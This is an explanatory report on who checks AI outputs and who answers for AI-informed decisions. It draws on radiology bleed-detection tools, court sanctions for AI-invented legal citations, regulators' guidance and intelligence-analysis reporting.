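# Who checks AI outputs and who answers for decisions based on them: AI specialists, professionals, organisations and developers

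## The people involved, the kinds of checking and the kinds of responsibility

Human oversight of AI is the practice of having people monitor an AI system and step in when its outputs are wrong or its use threatens harm. It matters most where a person makes the decision but sees an AI output first, as when a doctor reads a scan that software has already sorted or a police officer looks at a match that a face recognition system proposes. Such decisions are AI-informed, rather than made by the system alone. Oversight draws on two kinds of expertise. An AI specialist knows how to build, test or monitor AI systems, and may work for the company that supplies the system, the organisation that uses it or a regulator. A domain professional is expert in the field the decision concerns, such as medicine, law, intelligence or policing, but not in AI. People disagree about how to divide the checking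 between them and who answers when it fails.

Suppose a patient comes to an emergency department after a fall. An AI tool that looks for bleeding inside the skull marks the patient's head scan as clear. The radiologist on call, a doctor who specialises in reading medical images, looks at the scan and agrees, but the patient does have a bleed.

It is rare for an AI tool and a radiologist to miss the same bleed, but it happens. Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, ran three tools over 3,902 emergency head scans from a Stockholm hospital and confirmed bleeds in 176 of them. The best tool missed 17 bleeds and the on-call radiologists missed 24, with seven missed by both.

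### What each person could see

Only the radiologist had this patient's scan open while there was still time to act on it. The radiologist could also look at the patient's history and any earlier scans, and could reject or change the tool's output. But the radiologist could not see how the tool had done on other people's scans.

The developer, the company that built and supplied the tool (the "provider" in EU law), had results from thousands of scans but no information about the patient who fell. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2023) cleared one tool of this kind, Annalise Enterprise CTB Triage Trauma, based on test scans from five US hospital network sites. The developer's summary gives the results by type of bleed. On scans in thicker slices, the tool found 82% of acute bleeds between the brain and the skull, and 90% or 93% of bleeds within the brain tissue, depending on the setting.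 The FDA saw this evidence before the tool went on sale, and hears of serious failures afterwards if someone reports them. Its clearance covers using the tool to move suspicious scans up the queue, but excludes using the results "to rule out specific findings". A radiologist who took an unflagged scan as proof that there was no bleed would be using the tool outside its clearance.

The hospital is the organisation that deploys the developer's tool for radiologists to use (the "deployer" in EU law). Some hospitals have their own AI team. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) report in *State of the AI* that Mayo Clinic's team has put 17 algorithms into radiology practice, but they add that few published accounts describe practical experience of monitoring. Such a team can see how often a tool raises alerts, how often radiologists override it and whether either figure changes after a software update.

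The team may still miss the error in the example. A common way to monitor a tool is to compare its outputs with the radiologists' written reports. The American College of Radiology (2026), the main professional body of US radiologists, runs a national registry called Assess-AI that works this way, and hospitals can investigate scans where the output and the report differ. When the tool and the radiologist both miss a bleed, the output matches the report, so the scan counts as a success for the tool. Not every hospital monitors its tools. In *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, an interview study from 2025, ten participants were not doing so, many because their projects were still at an early stage of validation.

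Hospital managers work from budgets, staffing levels and incident reports, not scans. They decide which tool to buy, how long a radiologist has for each scan and whether a second person checks it. The decision about a second check can matter more than the choice of tool. At the Stockholm hospital, a second, board-certified radiologist re-reads every scan within a few days. According to the study's figures, these second readers found five of the seven bleeds that the on-call radiologist and the best tool had both missed, though a few days may be too late for a patient who has already gone home.

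### Case-level and system-level checking

The radiologist does case-level checking, which means judging whether one output is right for a particular case. The developer, the hospital AI team and the regulator do system-level checking, which means measuring how a system performs over many cases, before and during use. Neither kind of checking can replace the other.

Alexopoulos, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, pooled the published tests of FDA-approved tools and found that they detect 90.7% of bleeds, which means they miss about one in ten. A radiologist who catches such a tool in a miss can't tell from that one scan how often it misses bleeds, because a tool that misses one in a hundred, or one in two, will also miss one sooner or later.

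A run of good results is not much better evidence. A tool that misses one bleed in ten still has about a one-in-three chance of catching all of the next ten. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one miss, the radiologist would need 29 patients with bleeds. If 5% of scans show a bleed, that means reading about 580 scans, and somebody would still have to recognise the miss. Measuring the miss rate takes even more patients. Järlevi and colleagues had 176 bleeds and could place the best tool's miss rate only between about 6 and 15%.

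An AI specialist can be confident of a tool's miss rate and still not know which bleeds it missed. If 50 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the tool flags 45 of them and raises ten false alarms, it marks 945 scans as clear, and five of those are wrong. Somebody has to look at the images to find those five. In Stockholm, the best tool missed 17 bleeds among the 3,704 scans it marked clear, or about one in 218.

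That last figure depends on how common bleeds are among the patients as well as on the tool. Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*, tested an early version of the same product on 2,153 emergency scans in Geneva. There, 15% of patients had a bleed, compared with under 5% in Stockholm. The tool missed 53 of 331 bleeds, and about one in 33 of its "clear" results was wrong. A radiologist who moved from Stockholm to Geneva ought to trust a "clear" result much less.

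Radiologists can at least learn from system-level checking where to look hardest. Of the 53 bleeds that the tool missed in Geneva, 19 were fresh layers of blood two to five millimetres thick on the surface of the brain, mostly along the folds of membrane that divide it. A radiologist who knows this can give those folds a second look on every scan marked clear. But the people who measured the misses have to tell the radiologist reading the scan, who often works for a different organisation.

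### Three layers of oversight

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, build this division of work into a framework for human oversight. They argue that oversight needs at least three layers: real-time, systemic and compliance. The table follows one of their worked examples, a tool for finding bleeds on head scans.

| Layer | Who staffs it | What they watch | What they can do |
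|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The radiologists who report the scans | Each output, against the image and the patient's history | Ignore or override the output; ask for a second opinion |
| Systemic | Senior radiologists, heads of imaging services, clinical safety and quality teams, system designers | Alert rates, clusters of overrides, incident reports, usually weekly or monthly | Restrict or suspend the tool; have it retrained; change local protocols |
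| Compliance | Regulators, compliance officers, accreditation bodies | Audit findings, reports of harm, negligence claims | Order retraining; restrict or withdraw approval; impose sanctions |

Real-time oversight is case-level checking and systemic oversight is system-level checking. Compliance oversight checks whether the hospital and the developer are meeting their legal and contractual duties. The layers describe roles, so one person can work in two of them. For example, a radiologist carries out real-time oversight when overriding the tool and contributes to systemic oversight when later reporting a pattern of similar errors. Hospital management has no row of its own. Gaube and colleagues treat time, staffing and reporting lines as conditions that affect every layer, and they list time pressure, interruptions and high workload among the constraints on the radiologist.

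They also list automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output despite evidence against it, among the risks of the real-time layer. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, describe it as an inclination to trust automated systems too much. In the example, a radiologist with this bias would notice a faint bright line on the scan but dismiss it because the tool had not flagged it.

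A professional and a tool can make the same mistake even when the professional hasn't deferred to the tool. In the Stockholm and Geneva studies, the radiologists didn't see the tool's output, yet they missed some of the same bleeds, seven in Stockholm and six in Geneva. If their errors had been unrelated to the tool's, chance would have produced about two shared misses in each place. The likely reason is that small or faint bleeds are hard for both to detect. A radiologist's agreement with the tool is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks, even when the radiologist has judged the scan independently. The Stockholm figure is a minimum, because nobody re-examined the 3,517 scans that both radiologists and all three tools had called negative.

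### Responsibility, accountability and liability

When the bleed comes to light, someone will ask who was responsible. The question can mean several things, and a different person may be responsible in each sense.

Causal responsibility depends on what contributed to the harm, and here a great many people contributed. The patient might have been treated in time if the tool had flagged the scan, if the radiologist had looked for longer, if management had paid for an immediate second reading or if someone had chosen a different setting for the tool. According to the FDA's file on the Annalise tool, one setting catches 91% of acute bleeds between brain and skull on thin-slice scans and correctly passes 87% of the scans without one. A stricter setting correctly passes 97% of the scans without a bleed, which spares radiologists many false alarms, but it catches only 87% of the bleeds. Whoever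 chose the stricter setting helped to cause some of the misses, even though it may have been the right choice.

Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone entitled to ask, and to bear consequences for it. The radiologist must explain the reading to the patient. The hospital may have to explain why it bought the tool and whether it tested the tool on local scans. A person can be accountable for harm they did little to cause, as the head of a department often is.

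Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty for it. Fault-based liability requires proof that someone took less care than the law requires. Missing a bleed does not by itself prove fault, because careful readers miss some too. The second readers in Stockholm missed eight of 176, with the first report already on file. Strict liability is liability without fault, and it applies to a person or company however careful they were. The usual example is a manufacturer whose defective product injures someone. Which kind applies to an AI tool depends on the country and on whom the patient sues.

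Much of the disagreement over AI oversight comes from confusing these with one another. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm, and that overseers can become scapegoats for the failures of designers and organisations. The radiologist in the example was the last person to handle the case and is therefore the easiest to name, but that alone does not mean he or she should pay for the harm or be the only one to explain it. The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, written with a society for imaging informatics, places ultimate responsibility and liability for the care on both the practice and the physician who uses the tool. This is a professional body's position, and the College asks that nobody treat its guidance as a legal standard of care.

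### Training, certification and accreditation

People are similarly confused about what makes someone fit to check an AI system, or a system fit for use. Training in this setting aims to teach AI literacy, which means knowing enough to use a system sensibly and recognise its limits, short of technical expertise. The College's guidance recommends documented training for physicians who use a tool, with more after each new version. Under the guidance, they should also be able to do the same work without the tool and judge whether an output is valid.

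Certification is a formal finding by a recognised body that a person is competent. A person can have training without a certificate. The radiologists in Stockholm are board-certified, but a certificate in radiology is no evidence of skill in using AI, or vice versa.

Accreditation is a formal finding that a system, or an organisation's testing process, meets a standard. FDA clearance is a modest finding of this kind about a product, since the agency decided only that the Annalise tool was substantially equivalent to one already on the market. For hospitals, the College runs a recognition scheme called ARCH-AI, which requires a governance group, an inventory of AI tools, local testing before use and monitoring afterwards. *SIIM*, a June 2026 article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes plans for a formal accreditation programme based on lessons from that scheme, with approval expected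 in spring 2027. Even if the tool in the example had been cleared, the hospital accredited and the radiologist fully certified, the patient's bleed would still have been missed.

### Four views

People hold four main views on who should have caught that bleed and who should answer for it. Some say the professional who makes the decision must check the output and answer for the result. Others say AI specialists should test and approve the system, after which professionals may rely on it within its approved use. A third group argues that professionals cannot meaningfully question an AI output until they are trained or certified in how such systems work and fail. A fourth says the organisations that deploy AI and the developers that supply it should answer for its errors, because they control the conditions under which the person nearest to the harm has to work.

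## The view that the professional who decides must check the output and answer for it

On this view, the radiologist owed the patient a proper reading of the scan whether or not a tool had marked it clear, and has to answer for the missed bleed. The bodies that license doctors and the judges who discipline lawyers mostly take this position. They treat an AI system as one more tool, and have long held professionals responsible for how they use tools.

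### The argument for individual responsibility

According to this argument, the person who decides knows the facts of the case, can check the output, has the authority to reject it, and is someone the public can hold to account.

Professionals get to know a case by dealing with the patient or client. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, lists four kinds of mistake in AI-written legal work and what catches each one. A free look-up tool catches a citation to a case that does not exist. But for a brief that concedes a point the client needed to win, the only safeguard Hicks lists is a lawyer who knows the client and the case.

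The ability to check an AI's output comes from professional training. A lawyer has learned to read a judgment and a doctor to examine a patient, and neither skill depends on knowing how an AI system works. Pulse, a magazine for GPs, reported that committees representing British GPs passed a motion that "only a doctor with full training and appropriate levels of experience" would be effective in challenging an AI.

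The authority to refuse matters because it lets the professional stop an error before it does harm. No brief reaches a court until a lawyer signs it. If the lawyer signs without checking, someone else has to check it. In *Whiting v. City of Athens, Tennessee*, a US appeal about invented citations, Judge Bush (2026) complained that the court had to verify every citation in the briefs itself.

When people share a task, each can blame another if it goes wrong. Bush made a related point about ghostwriting, in which one person writes a document and another takes credit for it. Courts object to ghostwriting mainly because the true author could escape responsibility. A court cannot fine an AI tool, so it holds whoever signed the document to account.

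State medical boards, which license US doctors, are in a similar position. Their national body, the Federation of State Medical Boards, points out in *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (FSMB, 2024) that boards regulate only the physicians who use a tool, not the tool itself. A board can take away a doctor's licence but has no such power over the company that wrote the software. That explains why boards hold the doctor responsible, but it doesn't show that the doctor is best able to prevent harm.

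### What medical regulators and state laws require

Under FSMB policy, the physician is "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and should be accountable for any harm that occurs. A physician who follows an AI recommendation must be ready to give a reason. Following one without a reason may fall below the standard of care, even if the patient does well. A physician who rejects a recommendation should record why, and be prepared to defend the decision if the patient comes to harm.

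The General Medical Council (GMC), which licenses UK doctors, divides the responsibility. In its undated guidance, *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies*, it holds doctors responsible for the decisions they take when using AI. But the people who created, tested and updated the technology, "whether developers, employers or doctors", remain responsible for that work once the technology is in use. In the missed-bleed example, the radiologist would answer for the reading, and the developer and hospital would answer for any failure to test the tool properly. The GMC does not regulate medical devices, so it has far more power to hold the doctor responsible than the developer.

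In March 2026 the Medical Council of New Zealand, in *Guidance on using artificial intelligence in patient care*, told doctors to satisfy themselves that a tool is safe and suitable for the patient, and said that they remain responsible for all their clinical decisions. Pharmacy Business reports that Britain's pharmacy regulator has taken the same position on pharmacists, and that it also expects pharmacy owners to make sure the tools they buy are safe.

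Regulators have been less clear about what a responsible professional should do with an output. In *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the UK's health regulators, describes the available guidance as limited. It asks how far professionals should rely on, question or ignore an AI recommendation.

Disciplinary cases have not yet settled the question. Patient Safety Learning (2026), a UK charity, reports that the GMC received eight complaints about doctors' use of AI in 2025 and six in the first half of 2026. Only two of the 2025 complaints led to investigations, and the GMC has closed one of those.

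Some US states have written the professional's role into law. Texas Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, lets health care practitioners use AI to recommend a diagnosis or treatment if they review all the records it creates. Under California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, health insurers can deny or reduce care as medically unnecessary only if a licensed physician or another competent health professional makes the decision. An Illinois law of 2025 bars AI from making therapeutic decisions in mental health care and requires a licensed professional to approve any treatment plan that AI generates. Clinicians who review an output because the law requires it may still lack the information they need to disagree with it.

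Congress came closer to dealing with that problem in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which exempts some software that supports clinical decisions from regulation as a medical device. Bradley Merrill Thompson, a health lawyer quoted in Law360, said Congress reasoned that it could leave the matter to state medical boards because the decision was still firmly the physician's. But the exemption applies only if the professional can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations.

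The argument for individual responsibility also works only if an individual makes the decision. According to Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026), a Utah state office is going ahead with a pilot of AI-enabled prescription renewals, although the state's medical licensing board has called for the pilot to be suspended. In May, the Federation of State Medical Boards set up a group to draft recommendations for state boards. The group will focus on AI that works with little or no direct physician supervision (*Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup*, 2026).

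### Invented citations in court

US lawyers have had national guidance since July 2024, when the American Bar Association (ABA) issued Formal Opinion 512. Under the opinion, lawyers must have a reasonable understanding of what an AI tool can and can't do, though they need not become AI experts. They must also review the tool's output as closely as the tool and task require. State bars have followed, including the Alabama State Bar, whose 2026 formal opinion, *Artificial Intelligence Use*, concludes that AI creates no new ethical duties and that lawyers remain fully responsible for their work whether or not they use AI.

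Courts have enforced this duty much more often than medical regulators have. In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers for a passenger suing an airline over an injury filed a brief that cited seven cases invented by ChatGPT (Chief Judge Elrod's count in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, 2026). One lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real and believed the answer. Another had signed the brief without reading the cases. Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers have a "gatekeeping role" in making sure their filings are accurate. He also criticised the lawyers for standing by the cases after the court had questioned whether they existed.

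The leading English ruling is the High Court's *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025). In the first claim, a homeless man's barrister cited five cases that did not exist. Regan (2025), in *The insider*, notes that there was no accepted explanation of where they came from. A judge ordered the barrister and the law centre that had instructed her to pay £2,000 each towards the council's costs. In the second claim, a solicitor relied on research that the client had done with AI, and 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist.

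The High Court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. It found that the barrister's conduct met the threshold for contempt of court, but it referred the lawyers to their regulators instead of starting proceedings. It also expected organisations to act, and called on heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical steps to prevent further cases.

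How a lawyer responds when caught submitting AI errors can affect the penalty. In *Fletcher*, an American case decided in February 2026, a lawyer filed a brief with 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements. She first told the court that she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases", and admitted using AI only when the judges asked her directly. They fined her $2,500. Judge Elrod wrote that the penalty would probably have been lower if the lawyer had accepted responsibility, and that ignorance of the risks of AI was no longer an excuse.

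In *Whiting*, decided in March, two lawyers filed briefs with over two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact. When the court ordered them to explain how they had checked their citations, they refused and called the order void. Bush and two other judges fined them $15,000 each and ordered them to pay their opponents' legal fees and double costs. The judges also sent the ruling to the chief judge to consider disciplinary proceedings. The two lawyers made about as many errors as the lawyer in *Fletcher*, but they made them across three appeals, had both been disciplined before and defied the court.

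Bush adopted the rule that no filing should contain a citation that a lawyer has not personally "read and verified", whether it came from AI or anywhere else. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) notes that the court did not expressly find that the lawyers had used AI. The rule did not require that finding, because the lawyers had failed to verify their citations whether or not they used AI.

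The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes criminal cases in England and Wales, accepted much the same reasoning after it cited invented cases in an extradition appeal. It told the judge that generative AI may have been the immediate source of the error but that "the operative cause was human error", according to Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court*. The Law Gazette reports that the CPS used two false citations in its grounds of opposition and that a junior barrister then repeated them in a further document. The judge accepted the CPS's apology. A November 2026 blog post, *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026), quotes a *Guardian* report of another case, in which a senior crown prosecutor cited an invented precedent and two High Court judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory".

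*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Damien Charlotin had found 2,334 cases worldwide involving such material by 23 November 2026. Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks puts the number involving licensed lawyers at more than 800. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reports that a separate UK count reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October. These figures don't show how common the problem is, because they leave out fake citations that nobody noticed, and because the number of filings that used AI is unknown.

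The number of new cases may be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth quarter by late November. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools, so the fall gives this view less support than if fines had caused it. Bush thought that smaller fines had "plainly been inadequate".

Fewer fake cases do not necessarily mean that lawyers are checking more carefully. Elrod observed that AI errors now often involve false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases, which are harder to spot. In a Delaware dispute, a lawyer admitted to revising a brief with AI without verifying the citations, and filed a corrected version. According to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), the corrected version removed the quotation marks from the invented quotations but kept the inaccurate descriptions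 of the cases.

### A citation and a risk score

A legal citation is close to an ideal example of something one person can be held responsible for. A lawyer can look the case up in minutes in an authoritative source outside the AI tool, and Hicks's organisation, the Free Law Project, runs a free service that does this. The service won't show whether the case supports the argument, but any lawyer can find that out by reading the case. The lawyer can also delete the citation if it turns out to be false. Because whoever signs the document can do all of this, it is fair to hold that person responsible even when a colleague or client did the research.

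A risk score is different. Suppose a hospital's AI tool estimates each patient's chance of becoming seriously ill in the next 24 hours and gives one patient a score of 8%. The ward doctor can see the score but not how the tool arrived at it.

The doctor still has information about the patient that the tool lacks. A relative may have mentioned that the patient seems confused, or the doctor may notice that someone typed in the wrong blood pressure. Both are good reasons to set the score aside, and here the claim that the professional knows the case is well supported.

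The professional cannot check an 8% risk score for a single patient. No book or database contains the patient's true risk. The next day's events will not show whether the score was right either, because even if it was, eight in every hundred such patients will become seriously ill, and this patient may be one of them. To find out whether the score is accurate, someone has to follow a large number of patients with similar scores, which is system-level checking.

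A doctor who follows the score only when it matches his or her own impression of the patient gains nothing from it. The score can improve a decision only when it changes what the doctor would have done, and in those cases the doctor can't judge whether the score is right by comparing it with that first impression.

The FSMB accepts that doctors may not be able to explain step by step how a "black box" tool reached its recommendation, but it still expects "a reasonable interpretation" of how the tool got there and why following or ignoring it meets the standard of care. The doctor might say that the score is low because the patient's pulse and temperature are normal. That sounds reasonable, but the tool may have given more weight to something else, such as how often nurses had taken readings. Such an explanation can justify the doctor's decision without showing that the score was right. In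 interviews for the General Medical Council's *Doctors using AI share thoughts on its growing use in medicine*, doctors who used AI felt confident about managing its risks, but their confidence doesn't show that they catch its errors.

Having to justify a refusal also weakens the doctor's authority to refuse. The doctor may reject the score, but under the FSMB's policy has to record a reason and be ready to defend it if the patient comes to harm. That is easy when the tool has used the wrong blood pressure, but much harder when the doctor only has a feeling that the patient is sicker than the score indicates, even though experienced doctors are sometimes right about that.

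Making the doctor answerable ensures that someone has to explain what happened to the patient, but it is less useful against a fault in the tool. If the tool's scores are too low for patients with kidney disease, for example, the errors will be spread across many doctors, each of whom sees only a few such patients and has no reason to suspect a pattern. Investigating those doctors one at a time could leave the fault in place. Critics add that making doctors answerable leaves them with liability that belongs to others.

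The head scan falls between the two. If the tool flags a bleed, the radiologist can look at the marked area and judge whether blood is there. If the tool labels the scan clear, the radiologist can check that only by reading the whole scan, which takes about as long as it would without the tool.

### Refusing to rely on what one cannot check

Defenders of individual responsibility reply that professionals who can't check an output should not rely on it. The GMC already requires doctors to work within the limits of their competence, and the Medical Council of New Zealand expects them to be satisfied that a tool is safe before they use it. A doctor who follows a score without knowing whether it is any good has made a choice and can fairly be asked to defend that choice.

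The reply works for citations. A lawyer who can't find a cited case should leave it out, and this does the client almost no harm, because a case that doesn't exist wouldn't have helped.

In medicine, refusing to use a good tool can harm patients. In the Stockholm study, the best tool detected 17 of the 24 bleeds that on-call radiologists missed. Nobody knows how many of the 17 the radiologists would have caught with its help, and they would also have had to deal with its false alarms. But radiologists who refused to use the tool because they couldn't see how it worked would have lost the chance to catch any of them that way. Nobody would have recorded those misses as errors in the use of AI, so a regulator that looked only at complaints about AI would not have seen the harm from refusing.

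The FSMB warns that doctors who underrate AI may fail to use tools that could help their patients, and it says that boards should not ban black-box tools outright. Similarly, the ABA's Opinion 512 says that a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts need not read every contract, as long as the lawyer has already tested the tool on a smaller sample and found the summaries accurate.

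Both bodies therefore let professionals rely on some outputs they have not checked one by one, as long as there is good evidence about the tool. A lawyer can produce that evidence by reading a sample of contracts, but a doctor usually can't, because it would mean following hundreds of patients or more. The FSMB asks hospitals and others who choose the tools to give physicians performance reports and regularly review how well the tools work. A doctor can fairly be held responsible for reading those reports and using the tool within its limits, but only if someone else has done the testing.

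## The view that AI specialists should approve the system and professionals may then rely on it

Most professionals, like the doctor with the 8% risk score, can't work out for themselves how accurate an AI system is. Some people argue that they shouldn't have to. On this view, AI specialists should test a system and approve it for a stated use, and professionals may then rely on its outputs within that use. In the missed-bleed example, the radiologist would answer for whether they kept to the approved use, and the people who tested and approved the tool would answer for how often it misses bleeds.

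### Blood tests and aircraft instruments

Professionals already depend on instruments they can't audit. A doctor who gets a potassium result from the laboratory doesn't ask for the analyser's calibration records, and few doctors could interpret them. A pilot in thick cloud has to rely on the altimeter, and is trained to trust the instruments over a sense of balance that can be badly wrong. Nobody faults either for this, because qualified people have tested the equipment and keep testing it.

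US regulators already split the work this way. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), its guidance on which software counts as a medical device, treats a program as a device if it turns the signal from a blood sample into a potassium level. The resulting number is "medical information", like anything else that doctors might tell one another about a patient. The maker has to satisfy the regulator about the program, and the doctor can use the number without checking the signal.

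A doctor can rely on a blood test and still question some results. If the potassium level is dangerously high and the patient seems well, the doctor sends a second sample, because rough handling can burst red blood cells and release the potassium inside them. To do this, the doctor needs to know how the test tends to go wrong but not how the analyser works.

The comparison with AI is weakest here. Laboratories have had decades to learn how a potassium test fails, while people using a new AI tool may have no list of the ways it fails. Running the same scan through the same software again will normally give the same answer, so it can't reveal an error the way a second blood sample can. A laboratory can also confirm a potassium level by another method the same day, but no method can confirm an AI tool's estimate of an 8% risk. The case for relying on specialists is therefore strongest for tools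 whose outputs they can compare with the right answer and whose failures they have found and reported to users.

### From error rates to one confidence rating

Ministers and senior officials have less direct contact with the system than a doctor does, because they usually see only an analyst's report. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) examines how UK analysts should tell them about AI-assisted intelligence. The Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, commissioned the study, and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of the Alan Turing Institute, published it.

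The team interviewed or held focus groups with 30 people, including intelligence analysts and other government staff. In January 2024, it ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to an invented election security scenario, using made-up outputs from an AI classifier.

Hughes and colleagues think analysts should use AI because there is far more data than people can read, and analysts who refuse the available tools may miss a threat. But the more technical detail a report contains, the fewer officials can follow it. Hughes and colleagues propose simplifying the detail at each step, which they call "dimensionality reduction".

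Suppose a system looks for social media accounts that a foreign state secretly runs. Technical staff might tell the analyst that 90% of the accounts it flags are state-run, and that it finds 60% of all such accounts. At a looser setting, the figures might be 70% and 85%. The staff would also report where the training data came from. The analyst would reduce this information to judgements of how accurate the system is and how consistent it has been, then combine them into a single "statistical confidence" rating.

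That rating helps the analyst choose words for the final report. UK analysts use the fixed vocabulary of the Probability Yardstick to state how likely something is, and they have a separate Analytical Confidence Rating. The minister might read only that a foreign campaign is highly likely, perhaps with a note that AI played a part. Most participants thought the final report would rarely need more detail than that.

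A single rating is easy to use, but it doesn't show what kind of mistake the system makes. In the example, the strict setting misses more state-run accounts and the loose one wrongly flags more genuine users, yet both might get the same rating. A minister about to publicly accuse another government should worry most about wrongly flagged users, while one deciding whether to protect an election should worry more about missed accounts. Hughes and colleagues would make technical details available on request, which helps officials who know what to ask for.

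### Why the analyst stays responsible

The analyst remains responsible for evaluating the error rates and other technical measures and reflecting them in the report. Senior officials have little time, and analysts expect them to accept confidence ratings without question. One participant said that a report requiring "any skill and interpretation on the part of a reader" had gone wrong. If the reader won't check, the analyst is the last person who can, and is also the one who has seen the other intelligence on the same question.

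The Butler Review of 2004, cited by Hughes and colleagues, found that several key judgements made before Britain joined the invasion of Iraq did not properly reflect the limits of the intelligence behind them. An analyst who turns weak test results into a reassuring rating could repeat that mistake.

But analysts may struggle to do what Hughes and colleagues expect of them. The researchers accept that opaque systems can make it hard for analysts to understand the limitations they have to convey. One system's output may also feed into another, so that errors build up. The study is not quite consistent about who is responsible. Its summary names the "intelligence function" that produces the report, while its conclusion names the individual analyst. If technical staff ran a bad test, it would be unfair to blame an analyst who read the results correctly.

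### Accreditation for systems, briefings for officials

Hughes and colleagues therefore recommend accrediting the systems. A central programme would check that each system met minimum requirements for robustness, security and transparency, and had a record of its biases. Each intelligence organisation would then decide whether a system suited a particular problem, and the programme would accredit the organisation's way of deciding. When the study came out in April 2024, the UK government had no agreed minimum technical standards or accreditation process for the AI systems it used.

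Under these proposals, analysts would be trained in how to question AI outputs. Ministers and senior officials would get a basic briefing on AI and how specialists test it. They could also choose to have a short session with an expert just before a high-stakes decision, though this might become unnecessary as they got used to AI. On this view, if specialists have tested the system and an analyst has interpreted the results, an official needs to know only what the rating means and why to believe it. EU rules on high-risk AI put more weight on the competence of the person overseeing the system.

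The officials in the exercise weren't ready to rely on a rating. They scrutinised the AI-based intelligence much harder than they normally would other sources, and wanted supporting evidence they could interpret for themselves. They trusted AI more to detect an event than to work out its cause. Several agreed that a formal scheme for approving systems would be useful.

The officials also differed widely in how much they knew about AI. Those with technical expertise led the conversation, which left those with less knowledge out of parts of it. One participant who admitted knowing very little about AI said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision." In a real meeting, the decision might then fall to whoever sounded most familiar with the technology. A plain rating would at least give everyone the same starting point.

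The exercise is weak evidence of how ministers would behave. Its 16 participants knew that researchers were watching them, and the system they considered was invented. The exercise also measured what made officials feel confident, not whether their decisions were better.

### Three working arrangements

In medicine and banking, one group already tests systems so that another can use them. The table compares the arrangements for medical software and bank models in the United States with those for health software in England's National Health Service (NHS). US medical software has two rows because the law exempts some of it from regulation.

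| Arrangement | Who checks what | Who signs | What the professional may take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical software that counts as a device | The developer tests it; the FDA oversees it, often reviewing the evidence before sale | The FDA, where the product needs clearance or approval | The tested performance, within the permitted use |
| US medical software that is exempt | The developer tests and describes it; the clinician reviews the basis of its advice | No regulator | The developer's account of the sources and tests, but not the recommendation itself |
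| Models in US banks | Experts independent enough to be objective test the model's design and results | Whoever the bank chooses; the guidance names nobody | That the model works for its stated purpose, within known limits |
| Health software in the NHS | The manufacturer and the hospital each assess how it could harm patients | NHS England authorises release for suppliers it assesses; the hospital makes its own risk assessment | That both have looked for hazards and tried to reduce them |

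### US medical software and the independent-review test

The 21st Century Cures Act sets four conditions for the exemption. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace. It must work from medical information, such as patient records and clinical guidelines. It must support a health professional's decision without replacing the professional's judgement. It must also let the professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that he or she doesn't rely primarily on them.

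A tool that looks for bleeding on head scans fails the first condition, so it remains a device no matter how clear its explanations are. The ward doctor's risk score would very probably be a device too. The FDA gives the example of software that predicts heart and circulation problems from familiar facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure. It does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software unless the prediction covers the next 24 hours. Clinicians making urgent decisions are unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation, and the FDA notes that automation bias gets worse under time pressure.

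The FDA recommends that developers who want the exemption explain to clinicians, in plain language, which patients the software is for, what information it uses, how they built it and how it performed in clinical studies. They should also identify any groups of patients for whom its performance is untested or very variable. For each patient, the software should flag missing or unexpected data.

Two of the FDA's examples show how the test works. One program, trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, recommends follow-up after a mammogram. It fails because clinicians can't tell which details it took from the patient's record, whether the developer kept the test data separate from the training data, or what the recommendation was based on. Another program ranks chemotherapy drugs. It passes because it gives clinicians the full reports of the studies behind the ranking and identifies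 which studies best match the patient.

US law therefore combines this view with the previous one. Specialists check the software that clinicians can't review, and clinicians check the rest. The clinicians' check is the weak part, because the exemption depends on what the developer intended the software to enable, and nobody has to show that clinicians carry out the review. To do the review properly, clinicians also have to judge whether the test data resemble their own patients and whether the developer followed good testing practice. These are largely questions for an AI specialist, and clinicians have to answer them from the developer's own account.

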